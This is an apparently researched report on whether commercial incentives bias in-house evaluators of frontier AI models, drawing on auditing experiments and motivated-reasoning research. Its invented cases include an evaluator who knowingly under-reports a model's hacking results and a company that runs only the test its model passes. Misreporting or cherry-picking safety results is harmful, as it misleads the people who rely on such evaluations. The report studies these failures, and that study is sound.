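# Do commercial incentives distort evaluators' judgments of their employer's AI models?

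## What in-house evaluators judge, and what counts as distortion

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model before they offer it to customers. Some tests assess quality, and others assess danger, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Outside organisations do some of this testing, but the companies' own staff do the core of it. An in-house evaluator is an employee who tests the models or judges the results before release.

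The employer earns money from a released model and loses it on a delayed one. The evaluator therefore knows the client-preferred conclusion, the answer that the party paying for the assessment wants, even if nobody states it. Knowing this may change what the evaluator honestly believes about the model. How far that could happen depends on how much of the work is judgment rather than measurement.

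### From the first test to the release

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that Anthropic released in September 2026, can serve as the example. AI companies usually report their tests in a document called a system card, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model gives both the results and the company's conclusions.

The first judgment is which tests to run. Anthropic's tests covered weapons, AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's conduct when it operates a computer on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from the following month, has headings for mental health, hallucinations and whether the models respect warnings. Even after the topic is chosen, it can be unclear what a test measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of a quiz on pathogens, which may measure the ability to build a weapon or only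 general knowledge of microbiology.

Running the tests is the part of the work closest to plain measurement, because evaluators count how many tasks the model solves. But the results still depend on evaluators' choices. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeat testing often shows that results are surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording, or that scoring methods have biases nobody had recognised. Evaluators also decide how hard to try to get a model to do something before they conclude that it cannot.

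Interpreting test results also requires judgment. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against that model. No test measures which weaknesses matter or how much.

The decision with the largest consequences is whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that itself tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, which concerns the making of known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. It also concluded that its measures did not show AI doubling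 the pace of its own development in a sustained way. Judging whether the pace has doubled requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI, and competent people can differ over that estimate.

They did differ over a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi objected to Anthropic's decision that this model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, and cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability, so it does not settle the matter. The blogger also says that staff gather a great deal of data and then decide by feel, but that most of their decisions are good.

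If a model has crossed a threshold, the company assesses its safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on both evidence and values. Staff write the system card, where they report measurements and choose the words and comparisons that accompany them. The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model. Some of these decisions come well before any customer sees the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and places alignment testing (checks on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) at the internal stage.

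### Four different failures

A decision to release a model that looks too lenient in hindsight may have gone wrong in several ways, and public debate tends not to distinguish them. The following cases are invented.

This report is concerned with distortion that the evaluator doesn't notice. Suppose an evaluator reads forty transcripts in which her employer's model coaches a beginner through a laboratory procedure. In six of them, the model catches an error that would have stopped the beginner. The launch is nine days away. Because the model explained itself badly, she attributes the six catches to luck and concludes that the model falls below the risk threshold. She believes her report, but she would have treated the same six transcripts as a warning if they had come from a competitor's model.

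Her colleague finds that the model completed fourteen of twenty hacking tasks but writes down nine, because fourteen would trigger new safeguards. This is knowing misreporting, since he judged the result correctly and then lied about it.

In another team, the evaluator correctly reports that the model crossed the line, but a vice-president overrules this honest finding and ships the model without the promised safeguards. Something similar happened at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) recounts that Andersen had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to professional standards, and that the firm's top leadership overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

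Lastly, a company might own two sets of hacking tests, know that its models do poorly on the older one and so look safer, and run only that one. Every figure it publishes is true, but its choice of test is favourable to it. A milder version is to choose favourable comparisons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complained that Google's safety report compared its new model with different predecessors on different measures, so that the new model always came out ahead.

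These categories can overlap. An evaluator may pick the gentler test because she has sincerely persuaded herself that it is better, in which case distorted judgment led to the favourable choice. A reader who has only the system card usually cannot tell which of the four occurred. Professional rules tend to address failures that people commit knowingly. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes the American accountants' code of ethics, which forbids members to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or to subordinate their judgment to others. An evaluator who sincerely misreads six transcripts would not break either rule.

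### How a wish becomes a finding

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people search for and weigh evidence in ways that favour a conclusion they want to reach, often without noticing. Later writers on auditing took up the account in Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990).

Motivated reasoning begins with a goal, which can be to reach the right answer, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), or to reach a particular answer (a directional goal). People often hold both at once. For example, an evaluator may take pride in careful work and also hope for a smooth launch.

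The directional goal then leads people to search their memory for facts and rules that would support the answer they want, and they find those first. In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to prefer extraversion. The first group recalled their own introverted behaviour faster than the second. An evaluator hoping for a low-risk verdict might similarly be quick to recall the last alarming score that turned out to come from a software fault.

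Motivation also affects how people weigh evidence. Kunda and B. R. Sherman gave people a detailed report of a study in which caffeine either worsened a serious disease or slowed it, depending on the version. Readers whose own habits made the result unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the study's method and rated its parts as less sound, including technical matters such as sample size. Their criticism presumably felt to them like ordinary scientific caution.

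On Kunda's account, a reasonableness constraint stops people from believing anything they please. They reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Readers who found the caffeine study's result unwelcome still rated its strong parts as strong, only less so. In another experiment, participants watched a man score perfectly on a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated him lower than those who expected him as a partner, but still above average. Motivation shifted these judgments within the range the evidence allows. Since each step in the reasoning is defensible, the person sees no bias in it and does not realise that the same knowledge might have supported the opposite verdict.

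Ambiguous evidence therefore leaves people more room to reach the conclusion they want, because they can choose among several defensible readings. Kunda cites research showing that people's tendency to rate themselves above average was stronger for ambiguous traits than for unambiguous ones, and that it shrank when the researchers supplied a specific definition. Zhou (2018), in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, makes a parallel point about auditing, that a vaguer standard makes it easier to argue that a preferred conclusion complies with it.

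Many capability thresholds are vague. One of OpenAI's, as METR quotes it, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward a known biological or chemical threat. Microsoft's policy defends qualitative thresholds as flexible, while xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks. An evaluator needs far more interpretation to decide whether help was "meaningful" than to compare a score of nineteen with a fixed limit of fifteen.

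Evaluators who want to be accurate may still be biased. Kunda conjectured that when people also want to reach a particular conclusion, trying to be accurate can make the bias worse, because they put the extra effort into building a better justification. She noted that nobody had yet seriously tested the two goals against each other.

She also acknowledged that most of the evidence for a biased search through memory was indirect, and that in a number of the studies the participants' prior beliefs could explain the result as well as their wishes could. The second problem matters a good deal for AI evaluators. Somebody who has assessed ten models and seen no catastrophe has some reason to expect none from the eleventh, and a lenient verdict based on that expectation may be mistaken even if the employer's revenue had no influence on it. To show that a commercial interest distorted a verdict,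 one has to show that the verdict would have been different had the interest been different.

### Auditors, and two accounts of why they fail

No controlled study of this kind on in-house AI evaluators appears to exist. The best-studied comparison is financial auditing. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor from an outside accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion on whether they follow accepted accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion. American law requires every publicly traded company to obtain one, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. The requirement dates from the 1930s, so researchers have many audits to study. Each audit ends in one of a few standard opinions, which researchers can count and compare with later bankruptcies and corrected accounts. Scandals have kept regulators interested, and a programme funded by the profession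 gives researchers access to working auditors for experiments. An AI evaluator's pay and position differ from an auditor's, so the findings should be applied to AI evaluators with care.

Auditors also distinguish independence in fact, which means being unbiased, from independence in appearance, which means having no ties that would make an observer doubt it. Moore and colleagues argue that American reforms have mostly served independence in appearance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, made audit firms rotate the lead partner on an account but let the firm itself stay on. In-house evaluators can hardly have independence in appearance, because they work for the company whose models they judge. They can still be independent in fact, and the dispute is over whether they are.

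There are two main explanations of how auditors lose their independence. Moore and colleagues say the economic one has dominated the field. On this account, the auditor weighs the fees and future business from going along with the client against the risk of lawsuits and a ruined reputation, then chooses either to do an honest audit or to collude.

Moore and colleagues call their rival account moral seduction. They accept that some auditors are corrupt but think unconscious bias is far more common. Pressure builds slowly, and each concession makes the next easier to defend, so what begins as unconscious bias may end in deliberate fraud. In their illustration, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in one year. The next year the client goes slightly over the edge, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear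 violation, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding it together.

Both accounts predict that auditors who depend more on a client will be more lenient, so a correlation between fees and favorable opinions can't show which is right. If auditors are lenient by calculation, heavier penalties and a better chance of detection should make their reports more accurate. Their private opinion of the client's books should stay accurate even when the published one is distorted, and investigators should sometimes find a memo that reveals the intent. If auditors are instead seduced into leniency, penalties for corruption should do much less, because people who think they are honest don't expect to be punished. Their private opinion should shift along with the published one, and lapses should develop gradually and be most common where the rules are vague. Investigators will often find no memo,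 because nobody had a corrupt intention to write down.

The threat of liability may not restore neutrality. Zhou points out that fear of lawsuits also gives auditors a directional goal, in this case toward excessive caution. An evaluator who fears being blamed for a disaster could overstate a model's danger through the same mental process that leads a colleague to understate it.

In 2006 the case for moral seduction rested heavily on general psychology. Moore and colleagues conceded that there was only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire lowers the quality of audits, and that studies of consulting fees conflicted. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was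 the greater risk. Experiments have since directly tested the prediction about private opinions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that participants' private judgments agreed with their slanted public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

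## Experiments on auditors who know which answer the client wants

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman varied whom their participants worked for. Other researchers have recruited practising auditors, kept them in their usual role and varied the pressure on them. These studies use much the same method. The researchers write a case about an invented company whose managers want a particular accounting treatment, prepare versions that differ in one respect, and randomly assign each auditor one version to read. If the groups give clearly different answers, the difference between the versions is very probably the cause.

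Many of these cases concern an audit adjustment, a correction that the auditor asks the company to make before it publishes its accounts. The correction would lower the reported profit, so the managers want it to be small or dropped. Researchers treat a smaller proposed adjustment as a move toward the client's preferred conclusion. But it is an ambiguous measure of distorted judgment, since an auditor who asks for too little may have come to believe the client's figure or may have given way while privately believing her own.

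### A phrase that auditors read both ways

Accounting standards sometimes make the choice of reporting method depend on whether an amount can be "reasonably estimated". In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked experienced auditors to decide whether a client could use an aggressive method, one that makes its accounts look better. The auditors were given different standards, so that finding the amount estimable would justify the aggressive method for some and the conservative method for the rest. The researchers also varied engagement risk, the risk that the auditor will be harmed by taking on the client, for example through a lawsuit.

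At moderate risk, the auditors in Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment allowed the aggressive method and justified it with whichever reading of the phrase supported it. At high risk, they insisted on conservative reporting and interpreted the phrase to match. A general habit of reading the phrase loosely could not produce this pattern, because a loose reading helped the client under one standard and hurt it under the other. The auditors may sincerely have seen the phrase differently, as the theory of motivated reasoning predicts, or they may have settled on a safe decision first and then looked for a way to justify it.

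The auditors behind the high-risk result had a different incentive, and their interpretation shifted with it, so the result doesn't show a return to neutrality. Zhou warned about this pull toward excessive caution.

Making auditors think harder about a client's accounting method can increase their bias, even though it is an obvious remedy. American auditing rules began around 2000 to require auditors to assess the quality of a client's accounting as well as its acceptability. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment on Auditors' Assessment*, Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003) found that auditors were more likely to accept the client's method if they were committed to the goal of supporting it, and that assessing its quality strengthened this tendency. The result fits Kunda's conjecture that trying to be accurate can make a bias worse.

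### A threat to replace the auditor

Koch and Salterio (2017), in *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure*, tested how auditors respond when a client's managers openly pressure them. According to *Auditor's Dilemma*, an article from the Smith School of Business at Salterio's university, the participants were 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions. Their case involved a company in merger talks and included both outright errors and difficult judgment calls. In the milder version, the managers asked the auditor to consider the adjustments in light of the merger. In the blunter version, they said the auditor should waive any further changes, and they tied the auditor's continued engagement to the success of the talks.

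Auditors who read the blunter version proposed smaller adjustments. But Koch and Salterio also measured how intense the pressure seemed to each auditor, and those who perceived it as more intense proposed larger adjustments. The second finding is weaker evidence of pressure's effect than the first, because auditors were randomly assigned a version to read but not a level of perceived pressure. An auditor who had already decided to propose a large adjustment might have perceived the managers' pressure as more intense for that reason.

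Das, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, adapted Koch and Salterio's two versions and added a second factor, the auditor's own income. A survey company recruited 95 external auditors, mostly in the United States. Eleven were partners, 42 were directors and the rest were managers of some kind. Each played the audit partner for Highpoint Electronics, a company with obsolete inventory. Highpoint had recorded a $2 million allowance for the loss in value, but the audit team thought it should be $7 million.

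Half the participants read that partners' bonuses came from the profits of the local office, for which this client was very important. The rest read that bonuses came from the whole firm's profits. In the explicit-pressure version, the finance chief said that Highpoint would probably appoint a new auditor if the firm reduced Highpoint's profit. In the implicit version, the auditor only had the impression that this might happen. Every participant then stated the smallest allowance they would accept without qualifying their opinion on the accounts. The averages were as follows.

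| Partner's bonus comes from | Implicit pressure | Explicit pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Local office's profits | $5.02 million | $4.39 million |
| Whole firm's profits | $5.30 million | $5.05 million |

The explicit threat lowered the acceptable allowance by about $440,000 across both bonus schemes, and the local bonus lowered it by about $470,000. Neither difference is large compared with the variation among participants' answers, which had a standard deviation of roughly $1.1 million. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. Das and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 for pressure, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if pressure had no effect. But they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the value to about 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

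They also claim that a firm-wide bonus shields auditors from pressure. The threat had a larger effect under the local scheme ($630,000) than under the firm-wide one (about $245,000), but the difference was not statistically significant in the standard test for an interaction (p = 0.20). They relied instead on what they call a planned contrast, which weights the four groups according to the predicted pattern. But the test they report has three degrees of freedom, as would a test for any difference among the four groups. Such a test can give a significant result even if pressure and bonus each have a separate effect and neither changes the other's effect.

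When the researchers asked how much the bonus depended on this particular audit, both groups averaged 3.38 on a four-point scale. If the two bonus schemes felt alike, it is hard to explain why they led to different allowances. The researchers reply that people can act on a made-up payoff without fully internalizing it.

The participants' concessions look more like bargaining than a changed opinion about the stock. Participants read that Highpoint's profit was unacceptable and needed correcting, and 91 of the 95 agreed at least somewhat that accounting rules required them to reduce it. But the average auditor under the mildest conditions was still prepared to give up $1.7 million of the $5 million in dispute. Some of the concession may be legitimate, since an estimate of obsolescence has a range, and Messier and Schmidt (2018) note that auditing standards are ambiguous about whether auditors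 must request correction of certain middling errors.

### Affinity, trust and good service

Auditors can also lean toward a client without any threat. In Koch and Salterio's experiment, auditors who felt more affinity for the client proposed smaller adjustments. *Effects of Client Pressure and Audit Firm Management Control Systems* (Salterio and Koch, 2015), a working paper apparently from the same project, gives two causes of this affinity: client managers who stress the interests they share with the auditor, and the audit firm's own management systems, which may direct its staff's attention to the quality of client service. Salterio told the Smith School of Business that "I've never met an auditor who wants to be bribed", but that he had met many who identified with the client's managers.

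Kerler (2005), in *The Effects of Auditors’ Trust in Client Management on Auditors’ Judgments*, studied both trust in a client's managers and the client's financial importance. In one experiment, 89 professional auditors read about a client they had audited before. They trusted its managers more if the earlier audits had been pleasant, and those who trusted the managers more saw less risk of fraud. In another, Kerler varied the client's financial importance and asked auditors whether the client's preferred way of recording revenue was acceptable. Financial importance made no difference to their answers. Auditors who trusted the managers more were more committed to supporting the client's method, and the more committed auditors found it more acceptable.

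In an experiment by other researchers, however, reported in *The effect of performance feedback and client importance*, auditors made less ethical judgments about an important client than about a minor one in a task with consequences for the public. The two experiments used different tasks and outcome measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to assume that a bigger fee always produces a bigger bias.

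In *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust* (Messier, Robertson and Simon, 2015), auditors trusted a client's manager more after the manager gave way on a first adjustment, and they proposed smaller adjustments in total. However, they did not favour totals that would let the company meet stock-market analysts' profit forecast.

Being good at client service might have a similar effect on auditors. Ricci (2017), in *How Higher Performance on Client Service Affects Auditors' Willingness*, asked auditors to list ways they would serve a client well, such as being easy to reach. He set an implicit standard for the number of items so that some auditors thought they served the client well and others thought they served it less well. He also asked questions that led them to see good service either as progress toward satisfying the client or as a sign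 of commitment to it. The auditors then valued inventory that was becoming technologically outdated. The client's managers insisted, with little support, that it did not need a write-down.

In Ricci's dissertation, auditors who thought of their service as commitment valued the stock higher if they believed they had served the client well. Those who thought of it as progress valued the stock lower if they believed this, because they felt they had done their duty by the client and were freer to challenge it. The auditors' plans for further checks followed the same pattern. In the later version, however, *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors’ Willingness* (posted in 2018, revised in 2022), Ricci reports that thinking in terms of progress kept the better performers from being more lenient than the others but did not make them tougher.

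Ricci's main measure is useful because it is an estimate of what the stock was worth. An auditor who raises that estimate has changed her stated view of the facts, while accepting a low allowance may only mean that she has changed her demands. The findings on affinity and service may matter more for AI companies than those on threats, because an in-house evaluator is probably more likely to like and trust the colleagues who built a model than to get an ultimatum from them.

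### Auditors who did not give way

In *Does considering key audit matters affect auditor judgment performance?*, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2019) expected that client pressure would make auditors less sceptical, but found no such effect. Their 73 participants worked for two of the "Big 4" accounting firms in Germany and had an average of about six years' experience. The case concerned goodwill, the amount a company paid for a business beyond the value of its separate assets. If the business later proves to be worth less than its value in the books, the company must write the goodwill down.

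Alpha, a fictional electronics manufacturer, valued one of its business units at about €1.04 billion. The unit's book value was €730 million, so by Alpha's estimate it needed no write-down. The researchers deliberately included reasons to doubt the valuation. For example, Alpha forecast that revenue would jump 11 percent in a single year without investment keeping pace.

In the high-pressure version, Alpha was the auditor's only large client and its finance chief generally opposed adjustments. In the low-pressure version, Alpha was one of several large clients and the finance chief did not mind adjustments. On eleven-point scales, the auditors rated how likely the valuation was to be reasonable and how likely they were to demand a change.

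Pressure had almost no effect on how reasonable the auditors thought the valuation was (p = 0.90). In the simpler of two analyses, it also had no significant effect on how likely they were to demand a change. The other was a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. In that model, auditors under high pressure were more likely to demand a change, by about 0.9 of a point (p = 0.022).

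It is unclear how much pressure these auditors felt. The two descriptions were based on an experiment by Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde (2011), in which, according to Das and colleagues, auditors under high pressure proposed significantly smaller adjustments. In Germany, the high-pressure group expected more complaints from the finance chief, but only by a narrow margin. The groups did not differ significantly in how important they considered the client or how much pressure they felt to avoid an adjustment. The structural model also used data from only 70 auditors, fewer than the usual rules of thumb require.

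Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis mainly studied the effect of key audit matters, the most significant issues in an audit, which auditors of listed companies must now name in their public reports. Half of the participants were told that they would have to consider naming Alpha's valuation as one. These auditors found the valuation more reasonable than the others did, by about 1.1 points in the structural model (p = 0.039), although the simpler analysis gave a weaker result (p = 0.09). The researchers attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to be lax afterwards. An auditor who expects to warn the public about a figure may feel less need to correct it.

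Asbahr and Ruhnke (2019), in *Real effects of reporting key audit matters on auditors' judgment*, also found a licensing effect. Auditors who reported an estimate as a key audit matter proposed smaller adjustments than other auditors did, but considered the estimate no more reasonable. Implicit client pressure did not enlarge the effect. In Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis's experiment, by contrast, the auditors' judgment changed but what they demanded of the client did not. Evidence that auditors demand less of a client therefore does not show that they believe the client more.

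### Whether the reasonableness constraint explains the reversals

Some of the evidence from auditing fits Kunda's reasonableness constraint, the need for a justification that would persuade an outsider. In an experiment by Salterio and Koonce (1997), auditors had to rely on precedents because there was no authoritative rule. They followed the client's position when the precedents were mixed but not when the precedents all supported one accounting treatment, according to an earlier version of *Does considering key audit matters affect auditor judgment performance?* A similar constraint may explain why some auditors would not help a conceding manager reach the analysts' forecast, since a company that just meets its forecast invites suspicion.

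Koch and Salterio also use the constraint to explain why auditors who feel intense pressure demand larger adjustments. In their account, an auditor under moderate pressure can lean toward a client and still think of herself as an independent professional. Once the pressure becomes excessive, she can't, so she pushes back. Kunda's constraint alone implies only that auditors will stop moving toward the client at some point. To explain why they would move away, Koch and Salterio need an additional assumption about the auditors' self-image.

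That assumption can reconcile the conflicting results. If moderate pressure makes auditors more lenient and excessive pressure makes them stricter, the average for any group depends on how many of its members have passed their limit. Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis suggest that some of their auditors gave in to the pressure while others resisted, which left only a small average effect.

This explanation can fit almost any result, because these experiments compared only two levels of pressure and none of the researchers had said in advance where the turning point was. Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis first conceded that their pressure might have been too weak. They then argued that it must have been strong enough to trigger the constraint, because the auditors had resisted. Their measure of commitment to the client's position showed no effect of pressure (p = 0.55), which they also attributed to the constraint.

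Comparing the experiments casts further doubt on the idea that intense pressure makes auditors push back. The American auditors in Das and colleagues' explicit condition heard an open threat of dismissal and rated the pressure at 6.35 out of 7, but they demanded less than the others. The German auditors heard no threat and, if anything, became stricter. In *Concession, Contention, and Accountability in Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Ramsay, Bergner and Peffer (2015) tested whether a combative client makes experienced auditors more combative or more yielding. Their auditors were more likely to waive material adjustments when the client used contending tactics.

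Whether anyone predicted the reversal is also uncertain. The constraint itself dates from long before these experiments, and Koch and Salterio write that they predicted and found both smaller adjustments under explicit pressure and larger ones under pressure that auditors perceive as intense. But two earlier accounts, apparently of the same project, differ. A conference abstract, *Pressures on Audit Partner's Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making*, reports that auditors generally resisted the more explicit pressure and gave in to subtler kinds. In the 2015 working paper, Salterio and Koch report that auditors who perceived more pressure proposed larger adjustments, but their abstract does not mention that explicit pressure lowered them. Researchers often improve an analysis between drafts, and both effects may be real. Still, they seem to have finalized the prediction about explicit pressure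 after collecting the data.

The order is clearer in the study by Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis, who discussed the constraint before stating their hypothesis, predicted the opposite of what they found, and then used the constraint to explain the result.

Koch and Salterio checked their account by re-analysing an experiment that, according to the Smith School of Business, researchers had run with American auditors in 2003. Auditors who perceived more pressure were again less willing to accept the client's policy, which makes it less likely that the German result was a fluke. But the re-analysis doesn't establish causation, because the auditors again came to the case with their own perceptions of pressure. A better test would randomly assign auditors to several levels of pressure and specify the expected turning point beforehand.

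### What a written case can establish

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence on cause. When auditors who read an explicit threat accept a smaller allowance than auditors who did not, the client's honesty or the state of its warehouse cannot explain the difference, because both groups read about the same client. But most of the designs compare more pressure with less. In Das and colleagues' case, every participant knew what Highpoint wanted, and even those under implicit pressure rated that pressure 6 out of 7. The experiment can show what an explicit threat adds, but measuring the effect of merely knowing the client's preference would have required a group that did not know it.

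The sizes of these effects are harder to apply to real audits. The company was invented, so participants had nothing to lose by being strict or to gain by being lenient. Salterio argues that the bias must be stronger in practice, since it appears in the laboratory even without money at stake. But real auditors also face lawsuits, inspections and colleagues who review their files, any of which could make them stricter. Das and colleagues' case mentioned an annual regulatory review and a probing audit committee, though nobody from either was going to question the participants. How much such oversight would help is uncertain, because in an experiment reported in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives*, holding auditors accountable under auditing standards did not measurably reduce the influence of their incentives.

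Participants may also guess what the researcher is looking for, especially when a case explains how a partner's bonus works and then describes a client threatening to leave. Das and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they told participants that there was no right answer. In Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis's experiment, all the auditors had to imagine themselves as the partner in charge, but about 40 percent ranked below manager and might have reported what they thought partners do.

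The threat of dismissal is realistic enough. American law now puts a committee of the client's board in charge of appointing auditors, but Ricci cites interviews in which 97 percent of audit partners and managers said that the client's management still has significant influence over the choice.

These cases almost entirely leave out the passage of time. An experiment that takes a single sitting can't reproduce the four-year slide into deception that Moore and colleagues describe. Kerler came closer than most by describing earlier audits that had gone well or badly. But an auditor who only reads about last year's audit never had to defend its figures to her own firm, so she has no earlier decision of her own to protect when this year's figures look doubtful.

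## Experiments that vary who hires the judge and how the judge is paid

If an employer's interest distorts judgment, people who work for different sides should draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in three experiments in 2010. The first used professional auditors. The other two used members of the public and tested whether money or personal ties produce the bias.

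### The same accounts, read for the company or for an investor

The 139 auditors in the first experiment worked for one of the Big Four accounting firms in the United States and had about five years' experience on average. Each read five cases for which American accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a losing football team and recorded $212 million of goodwill. In another, a retailer sold memberships, some for life, and counted all the fees as income in the first year.

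Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into the company. The company's auditors approved its accounting in 29 percent of cases, and the investor's auditors in 21 percent (p = 0.037). Over five cases, the difference is less than half a case per auditor.

The auditors also gave the figure they thought correct, which is closer to a measure of belief. The company's auditors again favored the company more, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The test statistic reported with it (F = 4.07) would give a p-value of about 0.046, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The averages and spreads in the paper fit the reported p-value better. The evidence for a shift in the auditors' beliefs is therefore weaker than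 for a shift in their approvals.

Moore and colleagues also suspected that auditors might be more biased when they only have to accept a client's figure than when they must first estimate their own. They varied which task came first, and the order made no difference.

These auditors had unusual reasons to be strict. All of them were newcomers who had previously worked at Arthur Andersen. That firm had closed following a conviction for obstruction of justice, and some of its former auditors feared that the scandal would hurt their own reputations. Before they started, they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounting they saw, but their judgments still depended partly on which side they worked for.

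The gap between the two groups is also an imperfect measure of the effect. In four of the five cases, the investor's auditors were told that the company was a regular client of KPMG, one of the Big Four. The paper doesn't name the participants' employer, but if it was KPMG, both groups had some reason to please the company, and the experiment may understate the effect. On the other hand, no group worked for a neutral party. Auditors advising an investor may reasonably be more cautious than accounting rules require, and that caution could explain part of the gap.

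### Agents who earned money for accuracy

For the second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four. One person played the owner selling E-Settle, a company that resolved disputes online, another played a buyer, and the other two each acted as an agent for one of them. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller each announced what they thought E-Settle was worth, and their agents either endorsed the figure or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price, and the researchers paid those two according to how good a deal they got.

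Each agent also wrote a private report, which only the experimenter would see, giving as impartial an estimate as she could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued E-Settle at $14 million, and an agent whose private estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. An agent who knew that her public estimate was slanted therefore had a financial reason to correct it in the private report.

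The private estimates were still slanted toward each agent's own side, with sellers' agents valuing the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million (p < 0.001).

This is the main evidence that people come to believe a judgment that serves their side, but it has other possible explanations. The agents had already taken a public position and may have wanted to look consistent, even to the experimenter. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel more pressure to be consistent. The agents had also seen the valuation of their principal, the buyer or seller they represented, and people's estimates tend to move toward a number they have already seen. The agent's side still had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for the principal's valuation.

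### How much bias the agents thought they had

The agents knew that their role had affected them. They rated the bias in their private estimates at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 10 (powerful bias). But when Moore and colleagues asked for the effect in dollars, the agents' answers were far too small. The table compares those answers with the gap between the agents' average estimates and the professors' figure. It includes the third experiment, which used the same company and asked the same question.

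| Agents | Average private estimate | Distance from $14 million | Agents' own estimate of their role's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, sellers' side | $17.6 million | +$3.6 million | +$0.89 million |
| Second experiment, buyers' side | $9.8 million | −$4.2 million | −$0.13 million |
| Third experiment, sellers' side | $16.5 million | +$2.5 million | +$1.14 million |
| Third experiment, buyers' side | $11.3 million | −$2.7 million | −$0.61 million |

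The paper gives the first distance as $2.9 million, which does not match its own averages. The conclusion does not depend on that figure, or even on the professors being right about E-Settle. In the second experiment, the two sides' estimates were $7.8 million apart, and the bias the agents reported accounts for only about $1 million of that gap.

The agents also misjudged how accurate they were. They could bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', and winning the bet doubled the reward. In the third experiment, 57 percent took the bet, but only 25 percent of the estimates were that close. Telling people to correct for their bias is unlikely to work well if they underestimate it this badly.

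### What the experiments can say about pay and closeness

The second experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars by which the final price favoured their side. A third group received $3 and could receive up to $10 more in "future business", which the principal could award or withhold after the negotiation. This last arrangement resembles that of an auditor who wants to keep a client.

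Pay may have changed what the agents said in public. About half of those on the first two schemes endorsed their principal's valuation without reservation, against 17 percent of those hoping for future business. But two-thirds of the changes this third group suggested would have moved the valuation further in the principal's favour, so they were hardly independent. Moore and colleagues call the difference in endorsements significant, although the chi-squared value they print corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09.

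Pay had no significant effect on the private estimates, and the gap between the two sides did not differ significantly between pay schemes. Moore and colleagues conclude that having to answer to a partisan influenced private beliefs more than money did. They suggest that someone who has argued a client's case for money can explain her behaviour by the money and keep her beliefs, while someone without that explanation may resolve the discomfort by coming to believe what she argued. They proposed this explanation after the result, having predicted that a larger financial interest would produce more bias.

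The null result is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter. The 56 agents were divided between two sides and three pay schemes, leaving only about nine in each group. Their estimates varied so widely that the gap between the sides would have had to differ by roughly $8 million between two schemes to count as significant, which is more than the average gap itself. The stakes were also tiny, since a seller's agent who helped to raise the price by $2 million gained only a dollar. The private report could not affect the price, so pay could influence the report only by changing what the agent came to believe while working for the principal.

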